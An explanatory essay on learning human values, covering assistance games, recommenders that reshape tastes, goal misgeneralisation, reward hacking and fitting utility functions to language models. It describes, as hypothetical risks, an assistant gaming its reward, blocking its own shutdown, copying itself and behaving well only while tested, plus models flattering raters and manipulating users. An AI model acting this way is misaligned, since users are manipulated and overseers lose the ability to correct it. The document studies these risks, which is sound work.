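In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which researchers now often call an assistance game. Russell (2022) describes the simplest version in *If We Succeed*. A person and a robot act together and receive the same reward, but "the human knows the reward function, the robot does not". The robot starts with a probability for each reward function the person might have, and updates these as it watches her. In ordinary IRL the robot only observes, but in an assistance game the person knows that the robot is learning from her, so she may do something purely to teach it, such as picking out the mugs she wants on the top shelf.

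A robot that is uncertain about what a person wants has a reason to defer to her. Suppose it can order a dish that it thinks has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 5 to her and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −5. Ordering without asking is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot asks first, she will accept the dish only if it is worth 5 to her, so asking is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3 on average. For the same reason, the robot gains by letting her switch it off.

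All of the extra value comes from her knowledge. If she has never tried the dish and refuses anything unfamiliar, asking is worth 0, and by its own estimates the robot would do better to order without asking. In a related result, Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot assisting a fully rational person always has reason to remain under her supervision. If she makes mistakes, the robot will remain under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she wants, and even that may not be enough.

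More recent versions of the game often still assume that the person knows her own reward. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), her preferences can differ between rounds, but she acts on her current preferences in each round. Stuart Armstrong objects in *Learning (meta-)preferences* that people do not know their true reward functions. When someone says she wants to stop smoking and then lights a cigarette, the game's design does not determine whether the robot should believe her words or her action.

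### Whether to offer the durian

Russell has used durian to illustrate that people may not know their own preferences. Some people love this pungent fruit and others find it disgusting, so someone who has never tasted it cannot tell a robot whether she would like it. He says assistance games can be extended to cover such people. The person and the robot are then both uncertain about her preferences and can both learn about them, and the robot's job includes helping her do so.

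Suppose she is buying one dessert. Mango is worth 3 to her. Durian is worth 10 if she loves it and −8 if she hates it. A spoonful gives her a tenth of the pleasure or disgust of a full portion and tells her which it is. The value of each plan depends on the probability that she will love durian:

| Plan | 30% chance of loving it | 80% chance of loving it |
|---|---|---|
| Buy mango | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Buy durian without tasting it | −2.6 | 6.4 |
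| Taste a spoonful, then buy the better dessert | 4.8 | 9.2 |

She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that she will love durian. A robot that simply defers will let her buy mango and will learn nothing about whether she would love durian. Offering her a spoonful raises her expected utility from 3 to 4.8. In this example, a spoonful is worth offering whenever the chance is above about 9 per cent.

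Advice helps when the robot knows something she doesn't. It may have learned, for example, that 80 per cent of people with her taste in cheese love durian. The information matters most if the shop sells only whole portions, because she should then buy durian if the chance that she will love it is above 61 per cent, and mango otherwise. The robot should tell her what its estimate is based on, since its records may not fit her, and she may know about an allergy or a bad experience missing from those records.

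Once she has tasted the durian, the robot should defer to her choice, because that choice now reflects an experience the robot cannot observe. If she refuses durian because she has eaten it before, the robot should defer from the start. Her refusal looks the same whether or not she has tried durian, so the robot needs to ask.

Chan and colleagues found a similar sequence when they trained a robot to help a simulated learner. The robot first chose options so that the learner could experience them, then let the learner choose while it watched, and finally settled on the option that seemed best. A robot trained to help someone who already knew the rewards skipped the first stage. Their robot could override the learner's requests, but an assistant introducing a person to durian would do better to offer it and let her decline, since she may have religious or medical reasons for refusing, or may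 just dislike being managed.

Some untried things are more worth offering than others. Delaney and colleagues expect people to overlook their own tastes for things they rarely encounter or think they will dislike. An AI helper that learns only from past choices is likely to miss these tastes too, but offers of things people think they will dislike are also the most likely to annoy them.

People cannot sample some experiences, such as parenthood, before choosing them, and other parents' advice cannot settle whether a person's present or future values should count. Even when people can sample something, such as durian, a single taste can mislead if liking grows with familiarity. But a robot that keeps offering durian until a person enjoys it may be creating the taste it was supposed to discover. *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, a critique of Russell's book, raises the question of which preference-shaping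 situations a robot should guide people towards.

### A recommender that confirms its own estimate

Consider a film service that shows a new viewer whichever genre it estimates she is more likely to finish. She would in fact finish 50 per cent of thrillers and 60 per cent of documentaries. But the first few documentaries she tried were dull, so the service estimates her completion rates at 55 per cent for thrillers and 40 per cent for documentaries. It therefore shows her only thrillers.

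Suppose she likes a genre more as she gets used to it. Each month of thrillers moves her completion rate for them a fifth of the way towards 80 per cent. At the end of each month, the service sets its estimate for thrillers to the share she finished that month. It gets no new evidence about documentaries.

| Time | Thrillers: true rate | Thrillers: estimate | Documentaries: true rate | Documentaries: estimate |
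|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 55% | 60% | 40% |
| After 1 month | 56% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| After 2 months | 61% | 56% | 60% | 40% |
| After 6 months | 72% | 70% | 60% | 40% |

The service's initial estimate of which genre she prefers is wrong, but it is correct after two months because the recommendations have changed her tastes. If the service had shown her documentaries instead, and she had got used to them at the same rate, she would have finished more films every month.

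If the viewer's tastes had stayed fixed, the service would have kept showing her the wrong genre, for the same reason that the commuter Clara never tried Uber. Showing her an occasional documentary would have exposed the mistake. When tastes change, the timing of such a test matters. In the first month it would show that she prefers documentaries, but after six months it would show that she prefers thrillers, and the service would seem to have been right.

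The example assumes that exposure always increases liking, but real viewers may get bored. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes research on how people's interests influence what they choose to see, which in turn influences their interests. Other experiences can weaken this process, so it does not always escalate. Repeated choices may therefore reflect an existing preference, earlier exposure or both. The paper extends the point to AI assistants, whose users may phrase requests in response to earlier replies. For example, if an assistant always ends by offering a bulleted summary, its logs may soon contain requests for bulleted summaries.

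### Which version of the person to satisfy

After six months, the viewer really does prefer thrillers. Whether the service has been bad for her depends on whether we judge it by her old tastes or her new ones. Carroll, Foote and colleagues study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They let the person's reward function change during the interaction, partly in response to the AI system's actions.

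In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the first exposure, which has a reward of −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later exposure at 100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with 0 for leaving him alone. A system that adds up Bob's evaluation of each step at the time it happens will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement have much the same objective.

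Using Bob's initial evaluations throughout would protect him if the system started working with him before his conversion. If it started afterwards, it would keep him a conspiracy theorist and pull him back if he began to change his mind. Acting on initial preferences can also lead people into lives they hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but living as a poet would make him averse to that life. A system that acted on his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

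They compare eight objectives in all:

| Whose evaluations count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system may gain by making tastes easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | The system can ignore every earlier objection |
| The person at the start | Old tastes may become locked in |
| The person as they would have developed without the system | It gives up on helping people develop better preferences than they would have had anyway |
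| The person at each moment, with no influence on tastes allowed | The system may be able to do little or nothing |
| The person now, looking only one step ahead | Clickbait can still pay, and the system is less capable |
| One version of the person that designers trust | Someone has to choose the version |
| Every possible version, none of which may end up worse off than without the system | One dissenting version can block any action |

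Carroll and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF resembles the second objective, because raters judge answers after reading them. A language model can then score well by flattering the rater or hiding information. The match is only approximate, because a few minutes of reading may not change what a rater values. But it can change what a rater believes, so a rater may prefer an answer because it makes an error sound convincing.

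Changing how far ahead the system plans does not solve the problem. A short-sighted recommender gains nothing from spending months changing someone's tastes, but it may show clickbait that gets a click today and loses the user's trust later. Planning further ahead lets it account for that loss, but also lets it benefit from influencing the user slowly. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single objective will work everywhere. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without having solved the problem in theory.

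*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences. One way to measure a shift is to compare what the person would choose from the same options before and after. In the film example, the viewer's completion rate for thrillers rises by 22 percentage points in six months, so a limit of 10 points would have forced the service to change its approach during the second month. Applying the limit requires a baseline for how her preferences would have changed without the service, because friends might have got her interested in thrillers anyway. A simple limit would also count against a literature course that taught students to enjoy difficult novels. The paper treats preference change as natural and focuses on large or rapid shifts caused mainly by the system, especially those that leave people worse off.

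*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to stop their preferences from drifting. A recommender that treated every ignored film as disliked would infer their preferences incorrectly. Such feedback between users and the system also makes formal guarantees harder to obtain. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* allows preferences to change, but only in a sequence fixed before the game begins. It proves fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn if preferences can adapt during play.

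### Whether a utility function is the right goal

*What is ambitious value learning?* describes the most far-reaching version of the project, in which an AI system would learn an explicit utility function that captures what people care about, then maximise it and make the world better for them than they could have made it themselves. The post assumes unlimited computing power and data to find out whether behaviour could define such a function at all. The system could place a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of her life, and see what she did.

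Paul Christiano argued in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that the main difficulty would remain even with a complete table of what a person would do in every situation. A machine that copied the table would also copy the person's mistakes. To do better than the person, it would need information about which actions are mistakes, and the table does not include this. Russell gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine designed to assume that the player is perfectly rational might infer that the player wanted to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point formally in their theorem about planners and rewards.

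With such a table, the machine could answer the durian question by looking up what she chose after tasting it. But if she tried heroin and then kept choosing it, the machine would need some further standard to decide whether her later choices revealed a taste or showed that the drug had damaged her ability to choose.

One reply, in the comments on the post about ambitious value learning, is to learn in two stages. The system would first find out how people want their lives to go while they work out their values, perhaps with time to think and talk in a safe environment. It would then learn their full utility functions from how they behaved in those lives. The post's author answered that this still assumes a model of mistakes, in which people may be wrong about anything except how they want their lives to go. The assumption could be false, but the author thought the result might still be close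 enough to produce a great future. This is plausible, but the author also warns in the post that small errors in specifying a goal can have bad results.

The participant who suggested the two stages had earlier pointed out that someone with different life experiences would have different values, so the simulated lives might not yield a single utility function. Starting every simulation from the person as she is today would remove some of this variation. But she might still reach different conclusions depending on which arguments she heard first.

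Armstrong proposes using people's higher-order preferences to determine what counts as a mistake. These meta-preferences are preferences about one's own preferences or decisions, such as wanting to be less prejudiced or to stop procrastinating. The system would start from what a person's choices reveal and correct for a bias only if she would endorse calling it a bias. Someone who orders apple pie and switches to blueberry on hearing that cherry is also available might agree that the third option should have made no difference. But someone who politely takes the second-largest slice of cake, like Erna declining the last apple, would probably stand by her choice. The system would then follow this even higher-order preference over the general principle that an extra option should make no difference.

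This gives the system a source of corrections other than the researchers' list of biases. Armstrong acknowledges that it is unclear how to weigh preferences at different levels, and that the system could influence what people endorse by choosing which questions to ask. He suggests using behaviour the system cannot affect, such as the person's choices over the past year. That would reduce the risk of manipulation, but it could lock in last year's preferences, as in Bob's case. Meta-preferences also cannot make up for missing experience, since someone who has never tasted durian may wholeheartedly endorse her refusal to eat it and still be wrong about how it tastes.

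Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue against aligning AI systems with human preferences. They argue that people build preferences from reasons and values, that some values cannot be ranked on a single scale, and that preferences change with time and context. They also criticise the softmax rule for treating human error as random noise, when people make systematic mistakes. They propose that an AI system should follow standards appropriate to its role, and that everyone with a stake in that role should help negotiate those standards.

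A student might ask an AI tutor for the answer to every homework question and always rate direct answers above hints. A system that learned from those comparisons would give the student the answers, whereas one that followed the standards of good tutoring would explain the method and let the student try.

A defender of preferences could reply that the student also wants to pass the exam. Russell defines preferences as rankings of whole futures, including uncertain ones, and treats choices, commands, permissions and social institutions as evidence of those preferences. On this view, the comparisons are a poor measure of what the student wants, and the standards of good tutoring are a better one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people have such complete rankings. They still accept reward learning for narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh their values on a single scale.

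Role standards could settle some questions that choices leave open. They could require an assistant to explain the basis of its advice, accept a refusal, and not try to change someone's tastes to make them easier to satisfy. But an assistant that follows them would still have to learn what each person likes, and would face the same difficulties. The people affected may also disagree about the standards. A company might want its assistant to encourage frequent use, while a user's family might want it to suggest going outside. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather seek an agreement that each side can accept than average their preferences, although the sides may fail to reach one.

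## AI systems that form values from their own experience

When an AI system learns by trial and error, it is the agent, like the film viewer or the office worker in the earlier examples, and the people who build and use it are the observers. They start with an advantage because they chose the reward it learned from. But the AI acts on what it has learned to expect, and two AIs that earned the same reward in training can later pursue different things.

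### How a reward becomes a valuation

The Q-learner described earlier keeps one number for each option and moves it towards each reward. But a robot that clears tables will keep encountering cups it has never seen, so it has to estimate a cup's value from the cup's features. Each reward changes the weights it gives to the features that were present.

Suppose programmers give a café robot a reward of 1 for clearing a dirty cup and 0 for clearing a clean one. In the café where it trains, customers drink from red cups, and the clean cups are all white. The robot estimates a cup's value as

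value = w₁ × dirt + w₂ × redness

Its camera registers dirt with a strength of 1 and redness, which is easier to see, with a strength of 2. Both weights start at zero. After each cup, each weight changes by α × prediction error × the strength of its feature, so the weight on redness grows twice as fast. Learning stops when the estimate for a dirty red cup reaches 1, with weights of 0.2 on dirt and 0.4 on redness.

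| Cup | Reward | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty and red (training) | 1 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.0 |
| Clean and white (training) | 0 | 0 |
| Clean and red (new café) | 0 | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 |
| Dirty and white (new café) | 1 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |

Pursuing the goal "clear dirty cups" or "clear red cups" earned the same reward in training. The two goals conflict in a new café that serves drinks in white cups and sets out clean red ones, where the robot will clear the clean red cups first.

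A robot that is still learning will soon correct itself. With α at 0.1, its estimate for a clean red cup falls from 0.8 to 0.48, 0.29 and then 0.17, so after three wasted trips it prefers the dirty white cup. If the programmers froze the weights at the end of training, the robot will keep making the same mistake. The forum post *Two notions of a goal* draws this distinction between agents with a training cut-off and agents that, like people, keep learning while they act.

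The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, calls the robot's error goal misgeneralisation. He distinguishes it from specification gaming, in which an AI is rewarded for something the programmers did not want. For example, an AI playing a boat-racing game got a high score by driving in circles instead of following the course.

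Learned valuations can also stop an agent from having the experiences that would change them. Byrnes gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug because they expect addiction to be bad, even though their brains would reward them for taking it. Some people with an opioid addiction even alter their own reward by taking naltrexone, which blocks opioids' effects. Most of us would applaud them, but a programmer who relied on a reward to shape an AI's behaviour would have less reason to be pleased if the AI avoided or rewrote that reward.

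### Silver and Sutton's proposal

The raters in the previous section compared two soup recipes without tasting either soup. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) call this "human prejudgement" and argue that it prevents an AI from discovering strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. They propose that AI systems learn mainly from long streams of their own experience, with "grounded" rewards that measure what happens after they act. An AI tutor's reward could come from exam results, and a climate research agent's from measurements of carbon dioxide.

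Grounded rewards can still come from people. A user could report whether a cake was tasty after eating it, which Silver and Sutton consider better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe. The AI would then learn from experienced utility instead of decision utility. The rater who had never eaten celeriac would no longer mislead the AI if someone made the soup so that raters could taste it before judging it.

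Silver and Sutton's main example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. A proof checker is an unusually good source of reward, since a proof that passes is exactly what the programmers wanted. Few of the other reward signals Silver and Sutton list, such as profits, "likes" and heart rate, are as close to anyone's real goal.

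They therefore suggest letting the user guide the reward. Someone who asks an assistant to improve their fitness might get a reward function that combines heart rate, sleep and steps:

reward = a × heart-rate score + b × hours of sleep + c × steps

The assistant learns to raise this reward, while a second process adjusts a, b and c according to how satisfied the user is. If the assistant made the user walk so much that they slept badly, their complaints would lower c or raise b. Silver and Sutton argue that people could gradually correct a bad reward function like this, for example before an AI told to make paperclips used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set one another. They acknowledge that this process does not guarantee perfect alignment, and that people would have fewer chances to intervene if agents acted alone for long periods.

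### Which reward would produce the intended values

Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably learn in roughly this way, but thinks the proposal leaves the hardest question unanswered, because nobody has specified a reward function that would make such an agent care about people. A fitness assistant, for example, could raise its reward by strapping the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise and preventing them from switching the assistant off.

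Adjusting the parameters a, b and c does not help if every setting rewards something dangerous. Byrnes imagines a reward function with 100 signals and calls the range of possible settings "a 100-dimensional snake pit". Including the user's satisfaction in the reward creates another problem, because the assistant could then increase its reward by pressuring or changing the user, as the system that converted Bob to conspiracy theories did.

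In a follow-up, *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes adds that programmers write reward functions in code, not in natural language. He expects an agent to game the reward even if the function includes a neural network that has learned what people mean, though the network would change how the agent does it.

Silver had already given a partial answer in a podcast that Byrnes quotes. He said a system whose overall goal was human well-being, and that received people's signals of distress, would change course when its paperclips began to upset them. He did not claim to have a full solution and said making this safe would take an enormous amount of research. In a talk, Sutton questioned why people expect AIs that do not yet exist to be terrible and uncooperative. Byrnes replies that Silver and Sutton themselves reason about future AIs from their algorithms in their paper, so others can do the same.

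Much of this dispute is about whether corrections would come in time. The café robot made three wasted trips before its estimates improved, but those trips did almost no harm. Byrnes accepts that programmers can usually fix today's agents by switching them off, changing the reward and trying again. He expects this to fail once an agent can foresee the interruption and plan around it. Once an agent has copied itself to another computer, it is too late to correct the problem by lowering its estimate of that plan.

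Byrnes bases his argument on how such algorithms work, not on an experiment. His forecast that these agents would be indifferent to human life is a much stronger claim than that their rewards could be gamed. He exempts most of what language models did in early 2025, because they learned that behaviour by imitating human writing. He thinks a suitable reward function probably exists, but Silver and Sutton's sketch does not supply one. He suggests it might resemble whatever makes most people care about others, though he says nobody yet knows how that part of the human brain works.

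### Whether a trained agent wants its reward

The assistant with the paint shaker is trying to get a high reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that training with rewards need not produce such an agent. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that earns a lot of reward and would reliably choose reward over completing its task if it could not have both. For example, a reward optimizer that had learned to fetch pizza would choose the reward over fetching the pizza.

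On Turner's account, a reward changes an agent's network by strengthening the computations that led to it. Suppose the café has a button that adds 1 to the robot's reward counter, and the robot never encountered it in training. The robot places no value on pressing the button, so it will keep clearing cups. Its valuations are not about reward, although its programmers could describe it as a machine for maximising reward. But if it pressed the button by accident while still learning, the value it assigns to pressing it would start to rise.

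The main objection is that some agents do not need to press the button by accident first. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about the dispute, cites the writer gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. A robot that plans with a model of the world could work out that the button raises the counter, and press it without having tried it before. Turner added a note in 2023 that his essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly after each reward and do not plan with such a model.

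This limit matters for Silver and Sutton's proposal because they want agents to build world models that predict their rewards. Such an agent would still pursue the reward its model predicts. If it had learned to predict reward from redness, better planning would only make it more efficient at collecting clean red cups.

Turner has since said that reports of "reward hacking" by language models do not refute his argument. A model that passes a test by writing the expected answers into its code has found an unintended way to complete the task, but it may not be pursuing the reward itself. However, he now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. He also warns that different motives can produce identical behaviour. For example, when a model writes about getting a "higher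 reward", the phrase may just refer to doing well.

### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Researchers can try to learn what a language model values by asking it to choose between outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each model had to answer "A" or "B" to say which it preferred. They presented each pair in both orders and, in most experiments, asked each question ten times.

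They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ²:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)])

Φ is the cumulative probability of the normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose the first outcome 84 per cent of the time. The formula resembles the softmax rule, but it lets some outcomes' utilities vary more than others'.

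The choices of larger models fitted a single utility function better than those of smaller models. In the largest models, less than 1 per cent of the sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. When these models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, they named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

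Some of the fitted values were disturbing. GPT-4o appeared to treat about ten lives in the United States as equivalent to one in Japan, and to value its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. To calculate these exchange rates, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of N lives in each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

If two countries both have an a of 1 and their values of b differ by 2.3, one life in the first is worth ten in the second. This exchange rate grows exponentially with the difference in b, so it is sensitive to small errors. An error of 0.5 in the difference would change the rate to about 6 or 16.

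To check whether the wording mattered, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the request, relabelled the options and inserted the questions into long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, stayed highly correlated across these changes. The order of the options mattered more. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it often answered "A" regardless of which outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". The researchers interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, and averaging over both orders turns it into an even split. But a model that cannot compare the two outcomes, like the rater torn between a kind answer and a frank one, could equally produce an even split.

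All these variations forced the model to choose. When Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, let GPT-4o declare indifference, it no longer valued lives unequally. They also gave five leading models 180 survey questions and changed only the order of the answer scale or whether the model replied in words or numbers. The answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between the average answers of people in different countries.

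GPT-4o's forced choices may still be meaningful, even though it answered "neutral" when it could. If it were only breaking ties, it should have switched sides as soon as one option saved more lives, and an exchange rate of ten to one suggests that it did not. It may have chosen "neutral" because it had learned not to rank nationalities. To predict what it would do as a medical triage assistant, an observer needs to know whether it will be allowed to abstain.

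A good ranking also does not guarantee meaningful amounts. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested models' estimates of what a person would pay for things. If someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, they should pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. The models' answers were too inconsistent in this way for any single utility function to summarise them faithfully. The study tested judgements about a user's tastes and not, directly, a model's own preferences, but it is a reason for caution about exchange rates.

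### Preferences that do not motivate

People usually work harder for things they want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the same was true of seven language models. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices about whose lives to save, across different religions, species and nationalities, and about government policies. The utilities predicted 94 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting.

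Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts. The researchers told it in the prompt that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. The model had ranked this outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. A panel of three language models compared the results without being told which version had produced each one. The researchers also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the panel could detect better work.

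| First version of the prompt | Second version | Comparisons won by the first, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to make an effort | Does not | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Winning funds something harmful | No stated outcome | 40.5% |

The highly ranked outcomes made no detectable difference to the quality of the models' writing in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Urging the models to write better worked in 25 of the 28, so they were capable of improving. They also wrote worse when the sponsor would fund harmful causes, so they did respond to what the sponsor would fund. But the researchers had picked causes that the models had probably been trained to avoid, so that effect may reflect their safety training more than their fitted utilities.

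This result is evidence against using a fitted utility function as a general explanation of a model's behavior, but it does not show that the preferences were fake. A professional translator may care which charity a client supports and still translate every document equally well. To predict whether a model would mislead a user or abandon a task to get an outcome it prefers, researchers need to test those actions.

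### Allowing for a model's mistakes

The utilities fitted so far came from isolated choices. In a game with several rounds, an observer must also decide how far ahead the model plans. Suppose two players each receive ten tokens a round and can put some into a shared project. Each token contributed returns 0.5 to its owner and gives the other player 0.8. A selfish player with one round left should contribute nothing, because it would lose 0.5 on each token. But if the partner copies the player's last move, a token contributed now also brings back 0.8 in the next round. A selfish player who looks ahead will therefore contribute, and an observer who assumes the player ignores the future will mistake this for generosity.

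Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate preferences and planning together. Their utility function is

U = {θₘ × [(1 − θₐ)X + θₐY] − θₑ|X − Y| + θᵥE} / 10

X is the model's own earnings, Y is its partner's and E is the effect on the environment. θₘ, θₑ and θᵥ are the weights the model gives to money, equality and the environment, and θₐ is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner's earnings. In the one-round example, a player who cares only about money should contribute if θₐ is above 0.5 / 1.3, or about 0.38.

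Five further quantities describe how the model chooses: the β of the softmax rule, a discount factor, the chance that it considers only the current round, a tendency to repeat its last move, and the chance of a random choice. The researchers used Bayes' rule to estimate these together with the preferences.

They tested three models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, in three games lasting up to five rounds. The games were the shared project, one that required contributions to avoid a possible loss, and one that let players deplete a common resource. Each game had 500 scenarios, and the researchers gave the models the rule that their partner followed. They also gave the models 15 sets of standard one-off choices of the kind economists use to measure generosity and concern for the environment.

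Without instructions about what to value, the models looked much more generous in the one-off choices than in the games. They gave their partner's earnings about as much weight as their own in the one-off choices (θₐ around 0.5), but θₐ was close to zero in the games. Short-sightedness cannot explain the whole gap, because the models also earned more for themselves than the one-off choices predicted in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for.

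The researchers then instructed the models to adopt 23 defined sets of priorities. The estimates correlated with the instructions at 0.87 to 0.92 in the games and 0.83 in the one-off choices. The exact weights were less reliable. Models told to care only about the environment had an average estimated weight of 0.99 in the game about avoiding a loss, but only 0.42 in the game about a common resource.

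Assuming that the models planned perfectly made the estimates worse at predicting choices in new scenarios. Estimates from one game also helped predict choices in another, usually at least as accurately as assuming that the models followed their instructions perfectly. This is good evidence that the method captures something stable across the three games. But Abels and colleagues used only one wording for each game and each set of priorities, so they could not say how much rewording them would change the results. They also acknowledge that joint estimation does not uniquely separate preferences from decision-making. It depends on a list of possible mistakes, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies any such method must.

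### What observers of an AI can do

Observers can offer a language model the same choice repeatedly, almost as if for the first time, by starting each trial with an empty conversation. Economists cannot do this with people, who remember earlier choices. Abels and colleagues repeated 100 scenarios of each game ten times this way to separate a model's preferences from its inconsistency. However, repetition cannot correct a bias in the question or distinguish between explanations that predict the same choices.

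Observers can also choose the environment. To find out whether the café robot values dirt or redness, its programmers can offer it a clean red cup and a dirty white one. Such tests work for the same reason that a second environment helped identify the reward of the agent that could stay or move. But someone must first suspect that colour matters, and a language model's environment includes every detail of its prompt, any of which could matter. The kind of agent Byrnes fears might also recognise a test and behave well until it ended.

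Developers can also examine an agent's internal activity. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple statistical models, to predict a language model's utilities from this activity. In larger models, the probes were nearly as accurate as utilities fitted directly to choices. This shows that the network contains information about how it will rank outcomes, but not that it uses this information when it writes an essay or carries out a task.

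A developer can record both a learner's actions and its rewards, whereas Abdel Sadek and colleagues' observer sees only the actions. The programmers could see from the café robot's training record that every dirty cup was red, so they would know to test whether the robot valued dirtiness or redness. They could not tell from the rewards alone, because the rewards fit both equally well. If they also knew the robot's starting weights, its learning rule and how its camera registered each feature, they could calculate the 0.2 and 0.4 exactly. For a large neural network, they could repeat the training but would still have to work out what the resulting weights meant.

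Researchers can also change the record and train the system again to see where a value came from, which they cannot do with a person's childhood. If the robot's training had included clean red cups, only weights of 1 on dirt and 0 on redness would have predicted every reward, and it would have learned to ignore colour. Retraining a large language model from the start is expensive, but researchers can adjust an existing one. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73 to 91 per cent. Given Zhou and Ackerman's results, researchers would have to test separately whether the model's behaviour on other tasks had changed too.
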